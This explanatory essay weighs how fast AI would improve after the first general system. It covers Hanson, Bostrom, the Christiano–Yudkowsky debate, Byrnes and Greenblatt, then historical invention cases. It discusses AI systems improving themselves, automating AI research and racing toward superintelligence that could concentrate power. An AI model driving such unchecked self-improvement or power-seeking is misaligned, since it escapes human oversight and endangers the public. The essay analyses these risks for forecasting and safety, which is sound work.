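# How fast small improvements would follow the first working general AI system

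## The question and its first statement

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from human-level to far superhuman ability, and they have long disagreed about how quickly it would happen. The answer depends partly on fairly ordinary engineering. Suppose a developer builds an AI system that can do most of the thinking a person can. The system will probably be expensive and slow, and it will fail in ways its builders did not foresee. They will start to fix it, and rivals will do the same with their own versions. Most changes will make a system only somewhat better or cheaper. Who makes these improvements, how fast do they come, and does their pace determine the speed of the takeoff?

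The length of a takeoff determines how much time governments and the public have to respond. A developer that improves its system faster than others can copy the changes could also end up with more power than any company has now. For years the discussion relied on thought experiments. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) describes the period beyond human-level AI as a subject now moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

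### General, human-level, superhuman

Researchers disagree about what should count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The directors of the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that the AI company Google DeepMind launched in September 2026, use the term to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). *A Definition of AGI* instead requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and makes this testable using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities.

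Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers to define AGI on a scale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Under his proposed test, a system must first pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its details must then find no weak point after months of searching.

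The starting point for measuring the pace of improvement is the *first working general system*, meaning the first AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive tasks a skilled person can, at whatever cost. It is somewhat more capable than Legg's minimal AGI, which need only match most people, and less capable than full AGI, which must match exceptional people. The definition deliberately sets no limit on cost, so a system that needs a whole data centre to do one accountant's work would qualify, though it would be nearly useless until somebody made it cheaper.

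The endpoint of the takeoff is superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a much higher standard than outperforming the best individual in each field.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the book's chapter on the subject, lists his categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Takeoffs can also differ in how many developers go through them. One developer may get so far ahead that the others no longer matter, or several may advance close together. The length of a takeoff and the number of developers are separate questions, but each affects the other. A one-year lead hardly matters in a takeoff that lasts thirty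 years, but it lets the leader finish a month-long takeoff before anyone else starts.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that developers use to train an AI system, run it or experiment on it. Researchers measure how much compute a better method saves with a *compute multiplier*, or compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the method reduces the training compute needed for the same performance. If a change cuts the cost of a training run from $100 million to $80 million, with no loss of quality and no change in the price of computing, its multiplier is 1.25. Multipliers compound as long as the changes don't weaken each other's effects. Ten changes worth 1.25 each would together cut the compute by a factor of about 9.3, even if none of them was a breakthrough.

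Savings of this kind are already routine. According to estimates collected by Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year, and a newer estimate for recent models is nearer sixfold. Hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying these two factors by the threefold figure gives yearly growth of 11.25 times in "effective compute", the size of the computer fleet that developers would need to get the same results with the old methods. The sixfold figure would give 22.5 times, which shows how uncertain such numbers are.

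### Hanson's scenario of 2008

In his blog post "Emulations Go Foom" (22 November 2008), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave an early and unusually concrete account of what would follow a first working system. He wrote it during a long public argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether to expect a "foom", the nickname for an AI that improves itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from that argument.

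The first system in the story is a whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular human brain that engineers make by scanning the brain and simulating what they find. Hanson chose emulation because it was the AI scenario he understood best, and he assumed that no other kind of machine intelligence existed.

In Hanson's scenario, an emulation that costs more than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed, has little direct value. Exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Nobody funds a project with a 1% chance of success while it costs a trillion dollars, although society might gain from the bet. Hanson doubted that investors with that much money would believe the engineers, because too many clever-looking people make wild claims. Once the same 1% chance costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Their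 expected return would exceed the cost, since 1% of even one trillion dollars is ten billion.

Each group tries to make its emulation accurate before making it cheap, because it first needs one that works. Few investors tolerate ten years of losses, so most projects fail within a decade, and the remaining groups can learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative but very expensive.

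Hanson found it hard to see how the first project to succeed could be much more than a year ahead of the others. News of even a very costly success would draw enormous investment into the race, and he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. If the others had all taken very different approaches, they would have to retool before they could copy the winner, and the lead would be longer. The one-year figure is a judgement that depends on his guess about the number of approaches.

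The leading group now has to make its emulation cheaper. It tries many shortcuts in the simulation and checks that the emulated mind stays sane. Hanson expected savings of several factors of ten, which would be easy to find at first but soon become hard. He thought a few key insights would bring large savings, but that "most gains would come from many small improvements".

Some group begins to sell emulations when their cost falls well below the wages of a profession whose members are available for scanning. Selling makes leaks more likely, but the revenue is too large to resist. Gaining customers might take months or years, because regulators have to give approval and firms have to reorganise their work. The group that built the first emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell one may not be the first to reach a much lower cost, where the revenue is larger. A group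 that followed the right key insight may still be bad at managing the thousands of smaller details of innovation and production, or at dealing with its suppliers.

In Hanson's scenario, owners put their fastest brain emulations to work on improving emulations and computer chips. People find the easy improvements first, and the whole economy settles into a faster rate of growth. The leader becomes extremely rich but does not take over the world. Hanson thought a leading nation could at most become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution.

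Hanson's faith in small improvements came partly from the case of Douglas Engelbart, which he had described a week earlier. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave a public demonstration that included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group with the right insights could ever improve its way past everyone else, this one had a good chance. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as the key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

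One team's failure is weak evidence for a general rule, and Yudkowsky explained the failure differently. He thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself further, and that this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better text editor helps a programmer a little, but the programmer still has to do the programming.

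Yudkowsky also objected to the step in which costs fall. It assumes that people could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how its mind works, which seemed to him a far stronger claim than that they could build one. He argued that anyone who could do this without driving the emulation mad could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary, so much of the early saving would come from leaving things out. This answers the objection about feasibility fairly well. But Hanson's story mostly treats making a mind cheaper to run and making it better as separate, and it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other point, that a group that gets good at the first may soon find ways to do the second.

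That reply also limits how far the scenario applies to AI in 2026, which developers build by training neural networks on data. These networks contain no brain tissue copied as a precaution, so the case for large and easy early savings needs other evidence. Also unlike in the scenario, AI companies have been selling partial systems for years, so a first general system would enter an existing market. The race among several well-funded groups looks much like the one Hanson described.

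Present trends also suggest roughly how long Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" would take. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and methods together cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold saving takes five years, and a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Prices for a given score on standard tests have fallen faster, by thirteen times a year on average in one set of measurements. That rate would bring a thousandfold saving in under three years, though competition between sellers accounts for some of the drop. Hanson's easy early savings would arrive much sooner than this only if the first general system were unusually wasteful or the effort to improve it unusually large.

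### Bostrom's ratio

Waste and effort are the two quantities in a simple formula from Bostrom's book, though he uses grander words for them:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. A wasteful first system has low recalcitrance, because almost any competent change helps. Doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but the rate doesn't change if recalcitrance also doubles because the easy improvements have already been made.

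Suppose the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If resistance is constant, *I* grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel and growth is linear. If resistance falls as *I* rises, each gain shortens the wait for the next proportional gain, and growth is faster than exponential. In the formula, *I* can then become infinite at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that in natural finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before then.

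Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, so nobody can calculate the ratio as it stands. Researchers can measure the compute multiplier and the cost of running a system at a fixed level of performance, and either can partly stand in for intelligence. Neither captures a system's ability to do something no earlier system could do at any price.

Bostrom thought that resistance might be low for AI because of "overhangs", stocks of computer hardware and written content that a new system could suddenly put to use. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* found this half of the case weak, arguing that developers had probably used up both stocks already and that each could give only a single boost anyway. The reader also argued that fast-improving hardware helps all software, not just AI. If the reader is right, the argument for a fast takeoff has to rest on a huge rise in effort.

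Still, the ratio is a good way to sort the parts of the problem. Resistance depends on how much the first working system can be improved without inventing a different kind of system. It also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, for which the history of earlier inventions offers some guidance, and on whether progress comes in many small changes or a few large ones. Effort depends on how many developers take part, how much each adds to the work of the rest, and how quickly one developer's improvements reach the others, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. It also depends on whether AI systems come to supply most of the effort themselves, the point at which Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2008 debate, thought Hanson's scenario would stop holding. Effort divided by resistance gives the pace of improvement, and the length of the takeoff then depends on how far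 the system still has to go.

### How near the first system is in late 2026

The people who run Google DeepMind judged that nobody had built a full general system by the autumn of 2026. According to Constantin, Legg told the *Financial Times* in September that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The essay that launched the DeepMind Institute acknowledged that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. The directors expected those gaps to close soon.

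The same generation of systems does things that very few people can. The examples Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of Linux, and drafted repairs for them.

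In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 podcast interview, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The Decoder reported that he thought it could arrive in roughly two years, with full AGI three to six years after that. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. To pass his proposed "Einstein Test", a demanding standard, a system that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, which sounds much more like Legg's full AGI than the minimal kind.

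These forecasts imply a pace of improvement. If minimal AGI arrives around the end of 2027, Legg's three to six years put full AGI in the early 2030s. Hassabis's two to three years end during 2029. So two founders of the same company seem to differ by at least a year, and perhaps by four or more, on how long it takes to get from a system that matches most people to one that matches the best, though neither expects it to take only days.

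Company leaders have an interest in sounding confident, but their recent forecasts have been more accurate than their critics'. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Results over 18 months are weaker evidence about forecasts that reach into the 2030s.

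The starting point is hard to date because current systems are uneven. A system can prove new theorems, which is more than general AI requires, and still fail at some basic tasks that it does require. The first working general system may be the one in which developers close the last few gaps. By then they will have spent years making the rest of the system better and cheaper, so some of the easy savings that Hanson expected after the first success may already be gone.

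## How much is left to improve when the first system works

The *room for improvement* in a system is the total gain still available without inventing a different kind of system. It depends on how much developers improved the design before it first worked. Suppose a design could eventually run 10,000 times more cheaply than its crudest version. If developers have already found a factor of 1,000 by the time it can do a skilled person's work, a factor of ten remains. If the crudest version can already do that work, the full factor of 10,000 remains, including the easiest improvements.

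Nobody knows how much will be left to improve when the first system works, so researchers argue instead about how that system will come about. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects general ability to come out of a long commercial effort in which many firms have already improved almost everything they can. Yudkowsky thinks it may appear when a design passes some critical point. Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work, expects it to come from a kind of system that hardly anyone now takes seriously. All three think AI can go far beyond human ability, but they disagree about how much of that improvement will be left once a system becomes impressive, and how much work it will take.

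### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano made his case in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes it as returning to some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

Christiano argues that developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so if generality is valuable, they will take it as soon as they can get it, even if the system is slow and expensive. He adds that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that the more a thing would be worth, the more people are already working on it. So where many well-funded teams compete, they have probably already found any easy idea with a huge effect. If someone can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transforms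 it, and earned enormous profits in between.

He turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% to 4% annual growth, output doubles in about 20 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, which would be obvious.

On this view, the first working general system has no sharp starting point. Its makers and their rivals have already been selling slightly worse versions and have made the improvements that were easy for an industry of that size. Improvement then continues at about the same pace. Christiano argues that this holds even when AI takes over the work of improving AI, because if AI could do that work much faster than people, it would have taken it over earlier.

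Even Christiano's gradual version of takeoff would be quick by ordinary standards. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months and once more after another three. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of part of his argument, points out that his gradual version is still much faster than any mainstream view. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

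In 2021 Christiano thought Codex, a new code-writing model from the AI company OpenAI, was not yet useful. He expected a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, to speed up programming a great deal long before anything more dramatic happened. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much. By 2026 AI could rewrite very large programs, and companies had sold many weaker versions along the way. Christiano's prediction was right, and programming is a field very close to AI research.

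Progress in Go fits Christiano's view less well. DeepMind's programs overtook the best human players within a few years of the first serious attempt, and Yudkowsky counts this as a jump. Christiano replied that Go had been a hobby for individual programmers until a large company put a team on it. He first estimated that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, was about five years ahead of the old trend, but raised this to about ten after working through the ratings. So the first team to spend heavily on a neglected field can get about a decade ahead of the trend, though Christiano argues that nobody neglects general AI any more.

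Yudkowsky's best objection is that a field can attract heavy investment while little of it goes to the approach that succeeds. He compared asking "what about all that other AI research?" to asking why AlphaGo surprised anyone when so many firms were investing in better software. No other team of that size, with that much computing power, was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. Similarly, a reader of the debate pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Applying Christiano's rule therefore requires deciding, before the breakthrough, how broadly to define the field when judging whether it is crowded, and he doesn't explain how to do that.

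### The pile and the Flyer

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is the nuclear pile, an early reactor. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new splits that each split causes, so one split leads to an average of *k*ⁿ splits in the *n*th round. If *k* is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size over 10,000 rounds. If *k* is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds.

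He admits that a nearly critical pile existed an hour before the first critical one. Some earlier machine always looks like a forerunner. But the nearly critical pile produced little useful power, so no industry had grown up around such piles and made them efficient. He thinks AI that can improve AI may be similar, with a wide gap between a system whose improvements die out and one whose improvements lead to more.

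Counting neutrons reveals that a nuclear pile is nearing its threshold, even before it produces any useful electricity. If each neutron produces *k* more on average, then below the threshold one starting neutron leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1−*k*) neutrons. That total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. A threshold in AI could likewise be obvious to people who measured the right thing, even if company revenues showed no sign of it.

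Yudkowsky's next premise is that having most of the necessary parts does not give a system most of the effect, so one with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not be 95% as capable as one with all 20. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that engineers select AI systems for usefulness but evolution never selected chimpanzees for it, so a sudden jump in usefulness between chimpanzees and humans is little evidence about engineering. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises this answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

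How much is left to improve also depends on whether firms could profit from improving earlier systems. Yudkowsky argued that many technologies have little economic value when they are only nearly good enough. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations is almost worthless, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely helps when approval takes far longer. If nearly general AI earns little, few firms will spend money on perfecting it, and many easy gains will remain when general AI arrives. The premise that partial systems earn little now looks weak for software, where customers have paid for such systems for years, but it may still hold for cars and medicines.

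He expects some very simple improvements to remain once a general system works. A developer could use 100 times as many chips to get a brain 100 times as large, and could run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. But these gains need spare hardware. If the first system already fills the world's largest data centre, nobody can give it 100 times as many chips that year.

His other example is the Wright Flyer, the brothers' first powered aeroplane. Earlier prototypes existed, but none flew at a fifth of its speed. The brothers also spent very little compared with what the world was spending on other ways to travel. Christiano answered that the Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an ordinary industry as it improved. He added that so few people had been trying because the immediate payoff was small.

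Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano would also dismiss the atomic bomb. Christiano agreed that the bomb was a more extreme case than almost any other technology, but pointed out that it took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He estimated that it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more before the bomb significantly improved destruction per dollar.

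Christiano's answer about the Flyer is convincing on timing, but it supports Yudkowsky on how much is left to improve, because a machine that has to become much better before it matters has a great deal of room for improvement. The example doesn't support the idea that the machine's makers will use up that room in days. AI also differs from aeroplanes in a way that favours Yudkowsky. Unlike a bad aeroplane, the first working general system could help to design a better one if it were cheap enough to run, because designing AI is among the tasks that a skilled person can do.

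Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned whether other technologies are any guide to AI. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, so the smaller effect of an invention like the first telescope hardly matters. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher in the debate, replied that if one technology in 20 had a sudden large effect, he would start with about a 5% chance that AI would too. He would raise that figure if general intelligence differed in kind from what neural networks were already doing, but he saw little sign that it did. The achievements of 2026 fit Shah's view better, since they came from networks that developers had improved over several years.

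### A kind of AI that nobody has polished

Byrnes thinks general intelligence is a different sort of thing. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a future brain-like AI could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. As he reads AI 2027, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, closing the same gap takes millions of person-years, more than 30,000 times as much.

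Byrnes argues first from the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he takes it to be more or less a single learning method that starts from a random state. The whole design fits in a fairly small genome, and people invented farming, science and spacecraft without any change to that design. So there must be some learning method, simple enough for genes to specify, that can do all this, though nobody knows how it works.

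Byrnes also believes that language models lack it. Developers first train these neural networks to predict human text, and he thinks nearly all of their ability comes from this imitation. Imitation makes them useful early but naturally limits them to what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its abilities by itself. Whatever could stop it from becoming superintelligent would probably also have stopped it from doing anything impressive. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little more to take far beyond that.

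Because language models are so successful, a new kind of AI will attract little money or attention until it can do things that they can't, and by then most of the hard work will be over. Developers will then make the obvious improvements, such as adding neurons, increasing speed, strengthening curiosity, and having copies share what they learn. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train and run a human-level system. He expects this AI to need about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022.

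Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks that, in Bostrom's terms, resistance to improvement is low, so his forecast doesn't depend on AI systems improving themselves. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff from language models usually think that resistance is high and rising but that effort will rise even faster. Byrnes estimates that the whole transition would take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could complete it.

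Some readers doubted that a much better method is waiting to be found. One pointed out that several rival designs match the transformer, the standard design for language models, but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that the gains come mostly from scale. Someone else replied that these designs might instead all share a flaw. The brain is proof that a different method can work, but we can't tell from it how many separate discoveries it would take to get from an early imitation to a finished version.

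### Does slow progress need a bottleneck?

In reply to the list of obvious improvements, Christiano's side can argue that developers could use extra size, speed and copies *before* a system reaches human level, to make up for its weaknesses. By the time the system was as good as a person, they would already have used up those advantages.

Byrnes answers that if progress is slow, something must be slowing it, which he calls the rate-limiter. People can always say that one ingredient is easy and blame the delay on another, but they can't do this for every ingredient. The obstacle would have to let the new AI do impressive things yet keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one that would.

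The rate-limiter argument is weak because it assumes that the obstacle has to be one thing. Ten thousand changes that each made a system 0.1% better would compound to make it about 22,000 times better. If each change took one researcher two weeks, the work would add up to nearly 400 person-years. No single change would be a bottleneck, and nobody could tell from a list of ingredients why progress was slow. Byrnes admits in a footnote that there might be 10,000 obstacles, but refers back to his belief in a simple core of intelligence. The argument therefore gives his conclusion little independent support, since it works only for someone who already accepts the simple core.

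Even a simple core might take years to perfect, as AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He wrote that much of what makes modern language models work would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to work out. He added that an early brain-like system might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Researchers would need time to close that gap, and the shortage of chips would slow them down.

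If the early version is that inefficient, it will first be built in a huge data centre, which changes who gets there first. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers would probably combine the new method with language models, or feed it human examples, to get useful results sooner. Byrnes doubted that this would help, because a person who hears a strange remark asks what it means, while a system that only imitates would just repeat it. Greenblatt replied that developers need only find *some* way to benefit from human data, whether or not brains learn like that.

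The two sides also interpret AlphaZero differently. *The Problem*, a more recent case for fast takeoff, points out that AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals in board games and protein-structure prediction. Greenblatt points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Both are true, because the first claim is about how quickly a system improves during training and the second is about how long programs took to improve over the history of the field. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, but programmers had worked on Go for decades before that run.

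Greenblatt estimated how much more compute it takes to go from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one. He put the gap at about 5.5 standard deviations, which measure how far a player is from average. For AlphaZero, he estimated that each tenfold increase in compute added two to four standard deviations, so closing the gap took 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI systems at the level of top humans, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the whole gap would require about 38,000 times as much compute. A small team with a few chips probably couldn't manage a 300-fold increase, let alone a 38,000-fold one. With effective compute growing 11 to 22 times a year, the first would take about two years and the second about four.

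Another commenter disputed the idea that the new AI would impress nobody until it was nearly finished. Evolution works in small steps, they argued, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such parts, all hard to discover, researchers could find a few, build something impressive, and still face years of work on the rest. Byrnes replied that the partial versions would do nothing that language models couldn't already do. Someone else pointed out that engineers developed the steam engine through cruder engines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing from it until the last piece is in place.

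Researchers who copied the brain could be in the same position. But they would have no reason to stick to the finished design if a cruder one already worked, and evolution's history suggests that cruder ones do. On balance, Greenblatt has the stronger argument. Byrnes shows that a very short path is possible, but his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess, and it holds only if the core is simple, few separate discoveries are needed, and early versions are efficient.

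### Language models since Byrnes wrote

Byrnes's argument also depends on language models stopping short of general ability. Otherwise, one of them could become the first working general system before his new kind of AI attracted any notice. He wrote in June 2025 that language models would never reach superintelligence, whatever extra training and tools developers added. His test for general ability was whether a system could found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expected people to find out soon whether he was right.

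Progress in mathematics since then has gone against him. In 2025, a reader who worked a lot with mathematics commented that o3, then a leading OpenAI model, gave a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything difficult. The Navier–Stokes proof came later, followed in November 2026 by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI. No human text contained those proofs, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling at existing human knowledge.

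Byrnes's view that language models will never do everything a skilled person can is easier to defend outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof, and tests can show whether a translated program works, so developers can train a system on its own successes as well as on human examples. Running a company for years, by contrast, gives slow and ambiguous feedback. Current systems also still fail at some basic tasks. So he may yet be right, though that looks less likely than it did when he made the claim.

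Christiano's followers ask why nobody has already found this powerful new method, if it exists. Byrnes answered that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize, and that a result can be simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find. He admitted that sudden breakthroughs are rare when the profits are large, but offered a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis is no longer an open problem, but it stayed open for more than 160 years, so his point still holds.

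The proof does weaken a different claim by Byrnes, that language models would help find the new kind of AI only in the way a search engine or a programming library does. A tool that can help settle the most famous problem in mathematics might well find a better learning method. If AI systems join the search, the field becomes crowded, as Christiano's argument requires. The discovery could also come sooner. A thousand AI researchers working at human speed would finish 30 person-years of work in about 11 days, if they could divide it perfectly. Byrnes says he wouldn't much care who made the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But the world would by then already contain AI systems able to do original research, whereas his scenario assumes an unprepared world.

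In 2025 he expected the new kind of AI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. Legg gives minimal AGI an even chance by 2028. If both are right, the first working general system will probably grow out of language models, and a brain-like system would come later as a second jump, with its own room for improvement.

### What each starting condition leaves

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's accounts can both be partly true of the same system. Today's AI is uneven, and when developers close its last gaps, its value may jump because it no longer needs a person to step in. The parts they have already refined would still offer few easy gains. On present evidence, this seems the most likely way for the first general system to arrive.

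| Starting condition | How the first general system arrives | Room for improvement | How easy the early gains are | Main weakness of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished (Christiano) | Many firms have sold and improved slightly worse versions for years | Possibly still large, but with most of the cheap gains gone | About as hard as just before; progress keeps its earlier pace | Money can miss the right spot even in a crowded field |
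| Threshold (Yudkowsky) | A design passes a critical point, and earlier versions did little of value | Large, because few firms had a reason to perfect the earlier versions | Easy at first, especially if spare chips are available | Partial AI systems have sold well, and the Flyer took years to matter |
| New kind of system (Byrnes) | A little-known method overtakes language models | Largest: size, speed, copying and perhaps a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency | Very easy if intelligence has a simple core; years of work if it has many parts | Nobody has found the method, and language models may get there first |

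## What followed the first working version of earlier inventions

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Byrnes all cite history in their arguments, but mostly single moments such as the first flight or the first nuclear pile. For a few inventions, though, somebody measured the same quantity for years after an early version worked, so we know roughly how much the invention improved, how long that took and who did the work.

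### Steam engines in Cornwall

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that could pump water out of a mine. It burned a lot of coal because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. Coal mines could afford this because their fuel was cheap. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, had to bring their coal by sea from Wales, so their owners badly wanted engines that used less. Engineers rated an engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot on one bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

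*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) traces this number across several generations of engine. John Smeaton varied the parts of a small model of Newcomen's engine one at a time until he found the best arrangement. In 1772 he built a full-sized engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost twice the previous best. By then James Watt had patented a separate condenser, which let the main cylinder stay hot. Watt's engines reached 18 million at first and 26 million once he had settled the design.

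Progress then stalled. Watt's patent was very broad, and Parliament extended it to 1800. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal, and they refused to license the invention to engineers who wanted to improve it. Jonathan Hornblower had a promising two-cylinder engine in 1781 but could not develop it freely.

The end of the patent did not restart progress by itself. For eleven years the mine owners kept the money they no longer had to pay and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the duty, design and operation of each engine, and they put Joel Lean, a respected colleague, in charge. At about the same time Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine and chose not to patent it. Other engineers copied its layout, and it became the basic Cornish engine.

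The engineer William Pole, writing in 1844, reported that average duty had risen since 1821 from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million. Both figures had roughly doubled in 23 years, a rise of about 3% a year. Engineers used steam at higher pressure, cut it off earlier in the stroke, enlarged the boilers and took more care to prevent heat loss. Pole found the changes so gradual that he could hardly say who had made which.

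Mine owners had a reason to share information about their engines. Nuvolari explains in *Data for engineering design* that investors usually held stakes in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, and a good figure in Lean's report was an engineer's best advertisement. Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of British steam patents before 1813 but only 0.9% over the next forty years, when its engines were the best in the country.

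Nuvolari attributes the faster progress to the reports. The timing fits, but high-pressure steam arrived in the same two years and copper mining was expanding, so the reports were not the only cause. The idle years after 1800 show that freedom to copy was not enough to produce progress.

Shared measurements were especially valuable because nobody had a correct theory of the steam engine. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and he doubted the Cornish figures because he believed they violated a law of nature. The best engines had passed his limit by 1821. More than a century after Newcomen, a competent engineer could still badly underestimate how much steam engines could improve.

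The fast phase lasted until about 1846, after which further gains became harder to find. Average duty fell slowly once mining declined in the 1850s. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, note that most improvements came with new engines, because owners could not easily fit them to old ones. Engines therefore stopped improving in districts that stopped buying new ones.

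### Furnaces, rails and aircraft

The economist Robert Allen found the same habits as in Cornwall among the ironmakers of Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. He named them "collective invention" in a paper of that title (Allen, 1983). Cleveland firms spent little on research, but they needed new furnaces anyway, so experimenting with the design cost them little extra. When a firm built a blast furnace that was slightly taller or used hotter air, and it proved cheaper to run, the firm shared the details with its rivals through engineering societies, journals and visits. The next firm to build went a little further in the same direction. Over those 25 years, furnace height and air temperature rose in many small steps, and fuel use and costs fell.

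American steel rails improved faster than steam engines. Henry Bessemer patented his steelmaking process in Britain in 1855, but the first commercial attempts failed, mainly because producers could not control the phosphorus and carbon in the metal. He began selling steel in 1858. American mills took up the process in the 1860s under a shared licence that required them to open their plants to one another, and the leading engineers met often to share what they had learned. Bessen and Nuvolari measure progress by the price of a ton of rail minus the cost of the pig iron in it. That difference fell from $122 in 1867 to $27 in 1877, a factor of 4.5.

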